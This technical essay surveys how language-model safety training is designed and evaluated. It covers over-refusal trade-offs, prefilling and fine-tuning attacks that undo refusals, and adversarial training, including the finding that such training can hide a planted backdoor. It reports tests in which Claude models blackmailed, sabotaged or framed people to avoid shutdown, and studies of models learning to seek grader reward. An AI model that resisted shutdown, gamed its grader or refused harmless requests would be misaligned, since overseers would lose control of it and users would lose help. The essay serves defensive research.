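A model can fit a set of harmful role-play prompts by refusing all role-play. Adding ordinary harmless requests doesn't prevent this, because they contain no role-play. Harmless look-alikes that also use role-play force the model to decide whether to refuse based on what the prompt asks for.

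Equal numbers of harmful prompts and look-alikes don't push the model equally toward refusing and answering, though. In the two-answer model from the last section, a demonstration's push is proportional to how often the model gets that prompt wrong. The 8B model failed on about 38% of rollouts for the hardest half of the harmful prompts and 21% for a random half, but it wrongly refused only about 9% of rollouts for the training look-alikes. At the start, the mix with the hardest half therefore pushed about four times as strongly toward refusing as toward answering, and the mix with the random half a little over twice as strongly. This rough calculation fits the result that the hardest half led to more wrong refusals. Gupta and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that a broader range of harmful prompts teaches finer distinctions.

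The look-alikes were also easier than they could have been. Gupta and colleagues sampled four responses to each and dropped the 9% that the model refused every time, which are the hardest harmless cases. They chose among the rest at random, although they chose the harmful prompts by difficulty. A more balanced design would choose both kinds of prompt by failure rate. It would favor the look-alikes that the model refuses most often and get answers to the always-refused ones from another model or a person.

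A second experiment supports pairing the two kinds of case closely. López-Ávila and colleagues wanted Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. Training only on refusals raised the model's refusal rate on the harmful requests from 9.5% to 84.8%. But it also raised the refusal rate from 2% to 74% on XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process.

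The researchers then generated harmless counterparts to the harmful prompts, with the same topic but a different intent. Adding 4,986 of these to a training set of more than six times as many refusals cut wrong refusals on new harmless counterparts from 32.9% to 4.2%. Refusals of the matching harmful prompts fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. On 1,539 test prompts of each kind, the model refused 443 fewer harmless prompts and 64 fewer harmful ones. The same generator wrote the training and test pairs, so the benefit may be smaller on prompts that people write.

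The source of the answers also mattered. When López-Ávila and colleagues replaced answers from an outside dataset with ones the model had written itself, the refusal rate on XSTest dropped from 15.2% to 5.2%, though unsafe responses increased slightly.

Better protection doesn't always require more wrong refusals. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it produced unsafe content in response to toxic ones. On a set of borderline prompts, Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, at 0.8% and 0.2%, while Airavata-7B, a model for Hindi, did badly on both, at 40.7% and 11.7%. A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence of safety, but because these models differ in data, size and training, the result doesn't show that a team can make a given model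 stricter without adding wrong refusals.

Reasoning models show a similar pattern. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares two earlier training methods. Models trained with the first wrongly refused few requests but gained limited protection. Those trained with the second refused many more harmful requests, but often many more harmless ones too. A test therefore needs both harmful and harmless prompts. *RefusalBench* (2026), for example, supplements its 141 prompts about biological research with 15 that any well-trained model should refuse.

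### The difficult part of a refusal

Difficulty also varies within a response. In the earlier example of a 60-token refusal, the first token received 62% of the push because the model could already predict the rest. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) found that safety training does mostly change the first few tokens.

Qi and colleagues gave 330 harmful requests to the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, and 68.6% of its responses were harmful. When they made each response begin with "I cannot fulfill", only 5.4% were. The base model could already continue a refusal, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by making the model start one. They then compared the predictions of base and safety-trained models at each position in a harmful answer, and found that the predictions differed much more at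 the first few tokens than later.

This leaves a weakness whenever a response gets past its opening. When Qi and colleagues started a safety-trained model's response with five tokens of a harmful answer, the model went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens it did so 57.0% of the time.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace the pattern to the base model's confidence. Once a refusal has begun, the base model gives each following token a high probability, so the gradient at those positions is small. They prove that the gradient is small when the probability is close to 1. In their measurements, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens, but they count values around 0.5 as high for ordinary text. Under cross-entropy, a token with a probability of 0.5 still gets half the maximum gradient on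 its logit, so the later tokens do get some training signal.

The choice of training data is another cause. Qi and colleagues point out that people writing demonstrations don't begin a harmful answer and then change course. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never samples a harmful opening, so training rarely corrects what it would write next. Raising the weight on the later tokens of ordinary refusals wouldn't solve this, because those tokens follow a safe opening.

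Qi and colleagues therefore added the missing cases. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time, they trained the model on the refusal alone. The other half, they began the response with 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained the model to continue with the refusal. They also included ordinary instructions with the model's original answers, to preserve its other abilities. The next table shows the share of responses that were harmful before and after this training.

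| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Response starts with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Response starts with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automatically optimized suffix added to the prompt | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate on general instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, and its scores in math, programming and general knowledge changed little.

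These recovery examples are especially hard cases because a model is very unlikely to start refusing in the middle of a harmful answer. Cross-entropy therefore produces a large gradient on the refusal's first token. Dynamic Fine-Tuning would nearly cancel that gradient, and ProFit would mask the token.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a related explanation for the weak signal at later positions. Early tokens affect the prediction of every token after them, so the parameters behind them receive gradients from many positions, while a late token contributes little beyond its own prediction. To find positions where safety training had changed the model too little, the researchers looked for "base-favored" tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. They then trained the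 model on harmful examples, penalizing the logits of the 100 most base-favored tokens at each position.

The penalty cut the success rate of attacks that supply a harmful opening from 90.1% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 96.1% to 16.4% for Qwen-3-8B, and from 85.9% to 44.3% for Qwen-2.5-7B. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rate was about the same with the penalty (0.5%) as with recovery examples (0.8%).

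These results are better evidence for the method than the base-favored tokens are. Probabilities sum to 1, so wherever two models' predictions differ, each must give some tokens a higher probability than the other does. Finding base-favored tokens therefore doesn't show that learning is incomplete, and most of the ones Bach and colleagues found were punctuation, formatting and common words. The main results in both papers cover attacks and general ability but not refusals of look-alikes. Given what happened to Gupta and colleagues' models, a team should measure those refusals before adopting either method.

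### Safety examples that later training erases

A refusal that depends on its first few tokens is also easy to undo. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and after six training steps its rate of harmful responses had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. Fine-tuning the original model on a harmless task, summarizing conversations, raised the rate to 23.4%.

One remedy is to restrict how far later training can move the opening tokens. Qi and colleagues multiply each token's gradient by

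2σ(β × (log π₀ − log π)),

where π is the current probability of the training token and π₀ is its probability under the original safety-trained model. The factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was originally. If the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.1, the factor falls to 0.02 with β = 2, which they use for the second to fifth tokens, but only to 0.89 with β = 0.1, which they use after the fifth. With this restriction, training on summaries left the rate of harmful responses at 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good.

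Another approach is to reinforce the safe responses that later training is most likely to erase. A failure rate can't identify the prompts involved, because the model handles them when safety training ends. In *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) found these prompts by fine-tuning a safety-trained model on general instructions with 10% harmful examples mixed in, and repeatedly testing it on its original safety prompts. They put a prompt in the "vulnerable" group if the model answered it safely at the start but harmfully in any later test.

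Chen and colleagues found substantial overlap in which prompts were vulnerable when they changed the later task or the share of harmful data. Groups found with a Llama model also helped protect a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, reducing its harmful responses after later fine-tuning from 33.1% to 22.1%. A developer can therefore prepare a model without knowing exactly what its customers will train it on.

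Their method then repeats the safety training with two changes. It samples more often from whichever group currently does worse, in the manner of group DRO. It also trains the model to withstand small changes to its parameters, by minimizing

(1 − λ) × loss at the current parameters + λ × loss at slightly shifted parameters,

where the shift goes in the direction that raises the group's loss fastest. λ rises from 0 to 1, so the model first learns the safe responses and then learns to keep them when its parameters move.

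They trained Llama on 2,000 safety examples in this way and then fine-tuned it on four tasks, each with 10% harmful data. Afterward, an average of 24.8% of its responses to new harmful requests were harmful, compared with 34.5% after ordinary safety training. Accuracy on the tasks was about the same. When the later data for one task contained no harmful examples, the rates were 12.4% and 23.1%. These are large improvements, but a model that gives a harmful answer to one in eight harmful requests is still unsafe.

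Chen and colleagues also tested other ways of choosing the safety examples. The next table gives the share of harmful responses after fine-tuning on one of the tasks, classifying movie reviews.

| Safety training | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% |
| Only the examples that were not vulnerable | 34.0% |
| Only the vulnerable examples | 29.3% |
| Groups sampled in inverse proportion to their size | 28.6% |
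| No groups | 26.4% |
| Full method, with adaptive sampling | 20.0% |

Training on only the vulnerable examples worked better than training on only the others, but worse than training on all of them without distinguishing the two groups. Fixed extra emphasis on the smaller group also worked worse than treating the groups alike. The emphasis helped only when it adapted to the model's current performance, as Sagawa and colleagues had found with groups of sentence pairs. The version without groups achieved about half of the total improvement, presumably because it still trained on shifted parameters.

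### Choosing safety examples for later training

A developer who fine-tunes an existing model can instead mix some safety examples into the new training data. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, tested whether these should come from prompts the model already refuses or from prompts it fails. They attached the same one-sentence refusal to every prompt, so only the prompts differed. For all three models, attacks succeeded less often after training with the failed prompts.

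Their selection method replaces this two-way split with a score. It compares the model's internal activations when a prompt is followed by the safe reference response with those when it is followed by the model's own response. Prompts score highest when the safe response looks much more like a typical refusal than the model's own response does. After Llama3-8B-Instruct was trained on seven tasks with 1% additional safety data, the average attack success rate was 13.7% with examples chosen by this method and 59.2% with randomly chosen examples.

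In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), Pham, Thalanki and colleagues chose examples by type of behavior rather than difficulty. They sorted a safety dataset into refusals of harmful requests, safe answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, and answers to harmless requests. In trials with 50 added examples, refusals of harmful requests protected the model best. They then selected refusals spread evenly across different kinds of harm and added them to 20,000 ordinary instructions for training Llama 2 7B. The table shows the attack success rate.

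| Safety examples added | Random | Refusals spread over kinds of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Careful selection helped most at 150 examples, and by 1,000 the difference was within the margin of error. Adding 100 random examples to the first 150 reduced attacks more than choosing those 150 more carefully did. But larger safety sets made the models refuse more of XSTest's harmless questions, so a developer can't simply keep adding examples.

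Choosing prompts by behavior may fill the training set with requests that the model already refuses reliably. Choosing by the gap between the model's response and a safe one avoids this, but the largest gaps may all involve one or two kinds of harm. A developer could combine the two methods by reserving places for each kind of harm and filling them with prompts the model fails on. The set should also include harmless prompts that resemble each kind of harm, especially those that the model wrongly refuses.

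## Searching for new failures and training on them

Training on the hardest known prompts can only correct failures already collected. Adversarial training keeps searching for new ones, as RePULSe does with its second model. No search finds every failure, so the method's value depends on whether fixing the failures it finds also fixes those it misses.

### The objective and the loop

Much of the work on adversarial training concerns image classifiers. An attacker can change a picture too slightly for people to notice and still make the classifier get it wrong. To prevent this, adversarial training minimizes

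the average over training examples (x, y) of [the maximum over x′ in S(x) of loss(f(x′), y)],

where f is the model, x an image, y its correct label, and S(x) the set of altered images the attacker may use. The maximum inside the brackets is a form of hard-example mining, applied to the versions of one example. Training then alternates between two searches, one for bad inputs and one for better parameters:

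1. Hold the model fixed and look for the version of each example with the highest loss.
2. Take a training step on those versions, keeping the original labels.
3. Return to the first step, because the updated model has different weak points.

The usual way to look for bad inputs is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes how changing each pixel value would affect the loss, moves every value a small fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any value that has gone beyond the permitted change. It often repeats this 10 or 20 times. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and moving each one fully up or fully down alone gives 2^3072 versions. PGD tries only a handful of the possible versions, so finding no failure could mean either that the model is robust or that the search missed one.

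The set S(x) is also much harder to define for text. An attacker can change every word of a harmful request and still ask for the same thing, so in practice the set contains whatever the searchers think to try.

Adversarial training also needs much more capacity than ordinary training. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that networks large enough to fit all their ordinary training images hardly reached zero error on the adversarially altered versions in 100 passes over the data. Making the networks bigger helped only a little. Weighting some examples more heavily can lose its effect once a network fits all of them. These networks didn't, so the choice of which examples to emphasize should matter for longer.

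### Contractors against an injury filter

The injury filter that Ziegler and colleagues attacked and retrained in 2022 was part of a system that read three sentences of fan fiction and added a fourth. One model wrote candidate sentences, and the filter rejected those it scored as likely to describe an injury.

The researchers trained the first filter on 166,210 labeled story excerpts and then attacked it in three rounds:

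- Contractors wrote injuries that the filter scored as safe.
- GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' successes, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that still got past the filter.
- Contractors rewrote excerpts with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the filter's score.

After each round, they retrained the filter with the new excerpts included. The total stayed at 166,210 excerpts, and by the end about 11% of them came from attacks.

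The filter had been right to pass many of the excerpts that looked like failures. When labelers checked the training excerpts from each round, they marked 46% of the contractors' first attempts as injurious, 21% of the paraphrases and 62% of the rewrites. A paraphrase can easily lose the injury. Without the second check, most of the apparent failures from the paraphrasing round would have taught the filter to reject harmless text.

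Contractors took longer to find a new failure after the three rounds of training. The average time rose from 20 minutes to 44 without the tool and from 13 to 26 with it. If a contractor tries ideas at a steady pace and each has the same chance of working, doubling the time means training halved that chance. The remaining failures were also milder and more often involved injuries that the text only implied. But a contractor with the tool could still find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day. Both attack styles had appeared in the training rounds, so the times don't show how well the filter would withstand a style it wasn't trained on.

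On ordinary story continuations, the original filter and the final one each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. This result is reassuring about side effects, but it is almost no evidence about whether the filter improved, because two misses are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 0.01% to 0.3%.

The filter was also set very cautiously, and it rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. Judges hardly noticed any loss of quality, because the system could write another sentence whenever one was rejected. A chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be nearly useless, so a safety team can't gain reliability with so little loss of quality.

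### Reweighting inside the search

Standard adversarial training gives every altered image the same weight. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* introduced a method, GAIRAT, that gives more weight to images near the boundary between classes, on the argument that limited capacity should go where the boundary still needs adjusting. It measures closeness by κ, the number of PGD's K steps during which the model still classifies the image correctly. The paper's example of a weight is equivalent to

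σ(2λ + 10 − 20κ/K),

where λ is a setting, and the method then rescales the weights within each batch. With λ = 0 and K = 10, an image that holds out for three steps gets a weight of 0.98 before rescaling, one that holds out for seven gets 0.018, and one that never gives way gets 0.00005. Training therefore almost ignores the images that PGD can't defeat.

At first this looked like a clear success. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, then changed the attack slightly by multiplying the model's logits by 10 before converting them to probabilities during the search for altered images. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. The stronger attack takes 40 steps from each of five random starting points, instead of 20 steps from one.

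| Training | Unaltered images | PGD | PGD, logits × 10 | Stronger PGD | Stronger PGD, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 86.6% | 46.7% | 52.6% | 46.1% | 50.0% |
| Friendly adversarial | 88.2% | 46.8% | 68.6% | 45.8% | 69.3% |
| GAIRAT | 85.5% | 53.8% | 43.9% | 50.3% | 43.3% |

Under ordinary PGD, GAIRAT was 7 points more accurate than standard adversarial training. But an attacker can choose the attack, so the fair comparison is between the lowest accuracy in each row, where GAIRAT is almost 3 points behind. GAIRAT still gave some protection, since its accuracy never approached zero.

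Hitaj and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking, in which a model looks robust because its gradients no longer lead the search to the inputs that fool it. Giving ordinary PGD more steps had revealed little, but multiplying the logits by ten changes the direction of the search. PGD follows a weighted mixture of directions toward all the wrong classes, and the larger logits put nearly all the weight on the most promising direction. Scaling the logits made the attack weaker against the other two networks, so no single attack would have ranked the three methods correctly.

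GAIRAT used PGD to decide which images the model already handled, and the first tests of the trained model also used PGD. A safety team would repeat this mistake if it scored prompts with one automated jailbreak, gave little weight to the prompts where that jailbreak failed, and then reported the same jailbreak's success rate.

Friendly adversarial training instead uses milder attacks. Among the altered images that the model gets wrong, it trains on the one with the lowest loss. In practice, PGD stops as soon as the model errs, or a few steps later. If the model first misclassifies an image at step 3, standard adversarial training might continue to step 10 and train on a version with a loss of 6, while friendly training would use the version from step 3, with a loss of perhaps 0.8.

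The table suggests that using milder attacks reduces robustness very little. Accuracy on unaltered images was 1.6 points higher than with standard adversarial training, and the lowest accuracy under attack was 0.3 points lower. Like self-paced learning, the method avoids training the model on examples far beyond its current ability. It also never drops an example because the model gets it wrong, as a fixed loss cap does, so it avoids the main danger of down-weighting failures.

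### Searching inside the model

A team can also search for failures without finding the prompts that cause them. Latent adversarial training looks for small changes to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between prompt and response, that produce bad behavior. It then trains the model to behave well despite those changes. Many different prompts may cause harm through similar activations, so this training could protect against attacks that nobody has foreseen. The hope is similar for vulnerability-aware training, which prepares a model for shifts in its parameters.

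The approach still needs someone to specify which behavior is bad. It may also spend effort on activations that no real prompt would produce and miss prompts that move the activations further than the search allows.

More worryingly, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found in *Sleeper Agents* that adversarial training could teach a model to hide a behavior they had planted, while leaving the behavior in place. A search that stops finding failures is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

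### Training on near-copies of a failed test

The most informative recent experiment comes from Anthropic, whose Claude 4 models had misbehaved in tests built around fictional dilemmas. In one test, a model working as an email agent learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models resorted to blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of correcting this misbehavior in Claude Sonnet 4, measuring its average rate across three such tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

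They first tried an approach like adversarial training. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the tests, in which an assistant with a strong goal has an unethical way to achieve it. They then fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant didn't use the unethical option. Misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%.

Next they changed the responses by generating them with an added instruction to be open about uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They removed the instruction before training. The assistant still declined the bait, but it was more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation instead of just continuing its task. Misbehavior fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

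Finally, they tried a dataset that didn't resemble the tests. In these conversations the user, rather than the assistant, faces the dilemma. The user has a reasonable goal that they could reach by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant gives advice. The conversations involve no tools and no threat to the assistant. Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. Training on this dataset worked as well as training on the largest set of near-copies, with one twenty-eighth as much data.

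| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies, bait declined | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with responses that discuss values | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without rewriting the prompts | | 2% |
| Advice, without rewriting the responses | | 19% |

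The last row shows how much depended on the responses. Without the rewriting step, the advice data barely improved on no training at all.

It also complicates the comparison between the two kinds of prompt. The near-copies got the added instruction but, as Kutasov and colleagues describe them, not the rewriting. With the instruction alone, near-copies reached 3% and advice only 19%, though the near-copies had about ten times as many tokens. So the experiment shows that good responses to distant prompts can fix a failure that poor responses to very similar prompts barely reduce. It doesn't show that advice is better material than near-copies when the responses are equally good.

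Kutasov and colleagues think the better responses worked because they taught reasons as well as actions. Those responses may also have changed the model more per example. If a model already declines the bait 78% of the time, its own ordinary refusals are fairly predictable to it, so training on them changes little. Responses written under a special instruction are less predictable once the instruction is removed, and their gradients are larger. The researchers also mention that misbehavior fell by more when they put a different instruction, to stop at nothing, in front of well-behaved responses during training. This setup deliberately creates a hard case, and the result fits either explanation.

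The datasets differ more clearly in the held-out results. On an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a wider range of situations, the model trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall score for misaligned behavior. Training directly on near-copies of the test scenarios improved scores on the original tests but didn't reduce misbehavior on the audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had also trained on near-copies and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from those scenarios, though, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. This comparison is only supporting evidence because the two models differ in other ways too.

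Kutasov and colleagues trace the original failure to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They suggest that in other settings the model fell back on what it had learned before safety training, including stories about rogue AI. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Near-copies cover only a small part of such a gap, which would explain why they generalized so poorly.

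Two other results fit this explanation. Reinforcement learning reduced misbehavior on the tests somewhat faster when ordinary safety chats included tool descriptions and more varied instructions, even though the model never needed the tools. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail.

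Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for narrow faults, such as susceptibility to one particular jailbreak. They object to treating a symptom of a broad fault as if it were the whole fault.

### Explaining the rule before showing examples

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, suggest that demonstrations can generalize badly because the same demonstrations fit many different rules. They trained one copy of a small Llama model on documents that explained a preference for some cheeses over others, such as cream cheese over Brie, as a liking for affordable things. They trained a second copy on documents that explained the same preferences as a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed those cheese preferences. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, and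 the second took more pro-American positions on politics, a difference that the identical conversations couldn't have caused.

They then used this extra stage, between pretraining and fine-tuning, on the kind of misbehavior Kutasov and colleagues studied. The documents discussed a specification of how the model should think about being replaced and about protecting its goals. The fine-tuning data was simple one-turn conversations, while the tests put the model in charge of a company's email.

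| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B also needed only about a fortieth as many fine-tuning examples to bring misbehavior down to a given rate. On Qwen3-32B, however, fine-tuning with written-out reasoning worked about as well when the researchers used enough examples, and both approaches brought misbehavior close to zero on these tests. Explanation may therefore partly substitute for a very large number of examples.

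These tests were closer to the training than the cheese example might suggest, because the specification dealt directly with self-preservation, the motive the tests provoke. A model that reads about this motive and then resists it has generalized from one-turn chats to agentic work, but not to an unforeseen kind of failure.

When writing up a failure it has found, a team can add detailed rules to cover more cases or explain the reasons behind its existing rules. Li and colleagues compared these approaches by expanding the same five rules into two equally long documents, one with many detailed subrules and one with explanations. Both additions reduced misbehavior. With the bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify harmful actions 20% of the time, compared with 12% with the subrules and 2% with the explanations.

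### When variety favors the wrong lesson

Both experiments suggest that more varied training makes repairs less narrow, but reinforcement learning may be an exception. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, December 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during training. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favors strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that, whether or not it is what the developers wanted.

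With a fixed budget of 100,000 rollouts, a model trained on ten environments gets 10,000 attempts at learning to do each task properly, while a model trained on 10,000 environments gets only ten. Both models get 100,000 attempts to practice working out what the grader rewards.

An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, gives a toy mathematical model of a version of this. It assumes that reward-seeking starts with some advantage in skill and carries over between environments at least as well as task-specific methods do. Under those assumptions, reward-seeking prevails if the environments are varied enough, even if the AI rarely does it at first. *Physics of RL* acknowledges that several of its assumptions are unrealistic, such as the assumption that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help the AI when it is also thinking about the grader.

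A strategy can also spread without itself earning reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which the change in a trait depends on its covariance with success. In a simulation with GRPO, a trait that only accompanied good actions became more common even though it wasn't part of the reward, and a trait that accompanied bad actions became rarer. A trait that didn't appear in any response couldn't change.

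The evidence from real models is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers another. Later versions chose the behavior the grader favored more often. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect with the open model Olmo 3 and didn't find it. Both studies compared less training with more, so neither tested the prediction about variety.

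The prediction also doesn't contradict Kutasov and colleagues. A general strategy can be a good one, such as careful reasoning about ethics, which is also useful in many environments. The result seems to depend on whether the grader can distinguish that reasoning from responses that only look safe. If the grader rewards both, adding environments gives the model more chances to learn to look safe. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards. A team that adds variety to reinforcement learning should therefore include some test cases in which pleasing the grader and behaving well call for different responses.

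### Which failures to train on and which to hold back

Once a team trains on a failure it has found, that failure is no longer a reliable test. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this makes direct training risky when it lowers the measured rate of misbehavior without lowering the real rate by much, because the team can no longer detect what remains. Their evidence comes from one company's models, but the reasoning applies generally, and the GAIRAT episode is a milder example of the same problem.

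Before training on a new failure, a team can first check whether the fault is narrow or broad. Suppose a model gives out poison recipes when asked in a particular cipher. The team can try the same requests in other ciphers, in a foreign language and in role-play. If the model fails only in the original cipher, the fault is narrow, and training directly on examples of it is reasonable. If the model fails in several unrelated formats, the cipher failure is one symptom of a broader fault. Then it makes more sense to train on different material that addresses the likely cause, with responses that include the reasons behind them, and to keep the original failures for testing.

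The team should hold back whole families of failures for testing. If one paraphrase of a prompt is in the training set and another is in the test set, a good result may show only that the model has learned that prompt. Suppose a team finds 12 families of attack, each of which succeeds 20% of the time, and trains on eight of them. Success on those eight falls to 2%. If success on the four held-back families falls to 4%, the training has probably reached something the families share. If it stays at 18%, the model has learned to recognize eight kinds of attack, and new kinds will probably succeed about as often as before.

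Nobody wants to release a model with a known dangerous fault just to preserve a test, but a team can hold the failure back from training during development, when the model has no users to harm. The team can train on other material first and see whether the failure goes away. If it doesn't, the broader repair was incomplete, and the team should train on the failure directly or block it with a separate filter before release. Either way, the team needs new failures for the next test.

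Held-back tests also become less reliable when a team uses them to choose between versions. Suppose a team tries 30 datasets that all leave the true failure rate at 3%, and tests each resulting model on 300 scenarios. By luck alone, the best of the 30 will probably show a rate of about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues say that trying many variants of their datasets was one of the most important parts of their work, and most teams do something similar. So it helps to keep one more set of failures that nobody looks at until the choice is final. Any failure that appears there can go into the next round of training if the search has found new ones to replace it by then.

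## Testing whether a better average hides a worse tail

Suppose a team runs the same 1,000 prompts before and after safety training. Ten are critical, because a single failure could do severe harm, and the other 990 are ordinary. The table gives each group's failure rate and expected number of failures per run.

| Prompts | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Failures before | Failures after |
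|---|---|---|---|---|
| 990 ordinary | 2% | 1% | 19.8 | 9.9 |
| 10 critical | 0.5% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| All 1,000 | 1.985% | 1.04% | 19.85 | 10.4 |

The average failure rate falls from about 2.0% to 1.0%, while the critical prompts fail ten times as often. Running each critical prompt once will probably miss this increase, because the new model will produce no failures about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). The old model would produce no failures 95% of the time.

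Weighting failures by severity can reverse the result. If one critical failure does as much harm as 100 ordinary ones, total expected harm rises from 24.8 to 59.9 with the new model. The new model is worse overall whenever a critical failure does more than 22 times as much harm as an ordinary one.

Few safety benchmarks would allow that calculation. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them. In 166, the main or only measure was a pass or failure rate, and just 36 distinguished between levels of severity. The reviewers suggest multiplying each failure rate by how often people make that kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 4.9% of those involving hate. Such requests make up about 0.05% and 0.14% of real conversations, which gives roughly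 11 and 69 failures per million queries. These figures reflect real exposure better than the raw rates do, but they make self-harm look like the smaller problem unless the team also multiplies by severity.

### One answer per prompt

Many tests take a single greedy response to each prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* compared this practice with sampling many responses. The researchers gave five small open models 313 plainly worded harmful requests, without jailbreaks. For each request, they collected one greedy response and 10,000 random samples, and an automatic judge scored them all.

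| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of the models also depended on the number of samples per request. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after 1,000 samples.

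A request counts the same in the last column whether one of its 10,000 responses is harmful or 5,000 are, so the column does not measure how often the model fails. The figure can only rise as the number of samples grows, so it means little unless the team also reports that number.

False flags also add up over 10,000 samples of each request, but they probably don't explain most of the Llama result. The same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo, so it would have to wrongly flag Llama's responses far more often than Olmo's.

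With a cruder judge, most of the attacks counted as successful can be errors. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test with 100 responses to each of 50 harmful requests. A keyword check, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, gave a success rate of 100%. Manual inspection gave a rate of about 42%.

The number of samples needed per prompt depends on what the team wants to measure. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends at least three, because a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict over 20 samples only 92.5% of the time. But a prompt that produces harmful responses 30% of the time usually has a safe majority, so by this standard a test that labels it safe is correct.

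### Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

Taking 10,000 samples per prompt is too expensive for a long list. *Importance sampling* needs fewer, because it draws the responses from a second model that fails more often and then corrects for the difference. For one prompt and k sampled responses y,

estimated failure rate = (1/k) × the sum of h(y) × π(y)/q(y),

where h(y) is 1 if the judge finds the response harmful and 0 otherwise, π(y) is the probability that the tested model gives the response, and q(y) is the probability that the second model gives it.

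Suppose the tested model produces a harmful response once in 10,000 attempts and the second model produces it once in ten. In 500 samples, the second model will produce it about 50 times. Each occurrence is weighted by 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001, so the sum is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 0.0001. With 500 samples from the tested model itself, the team would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

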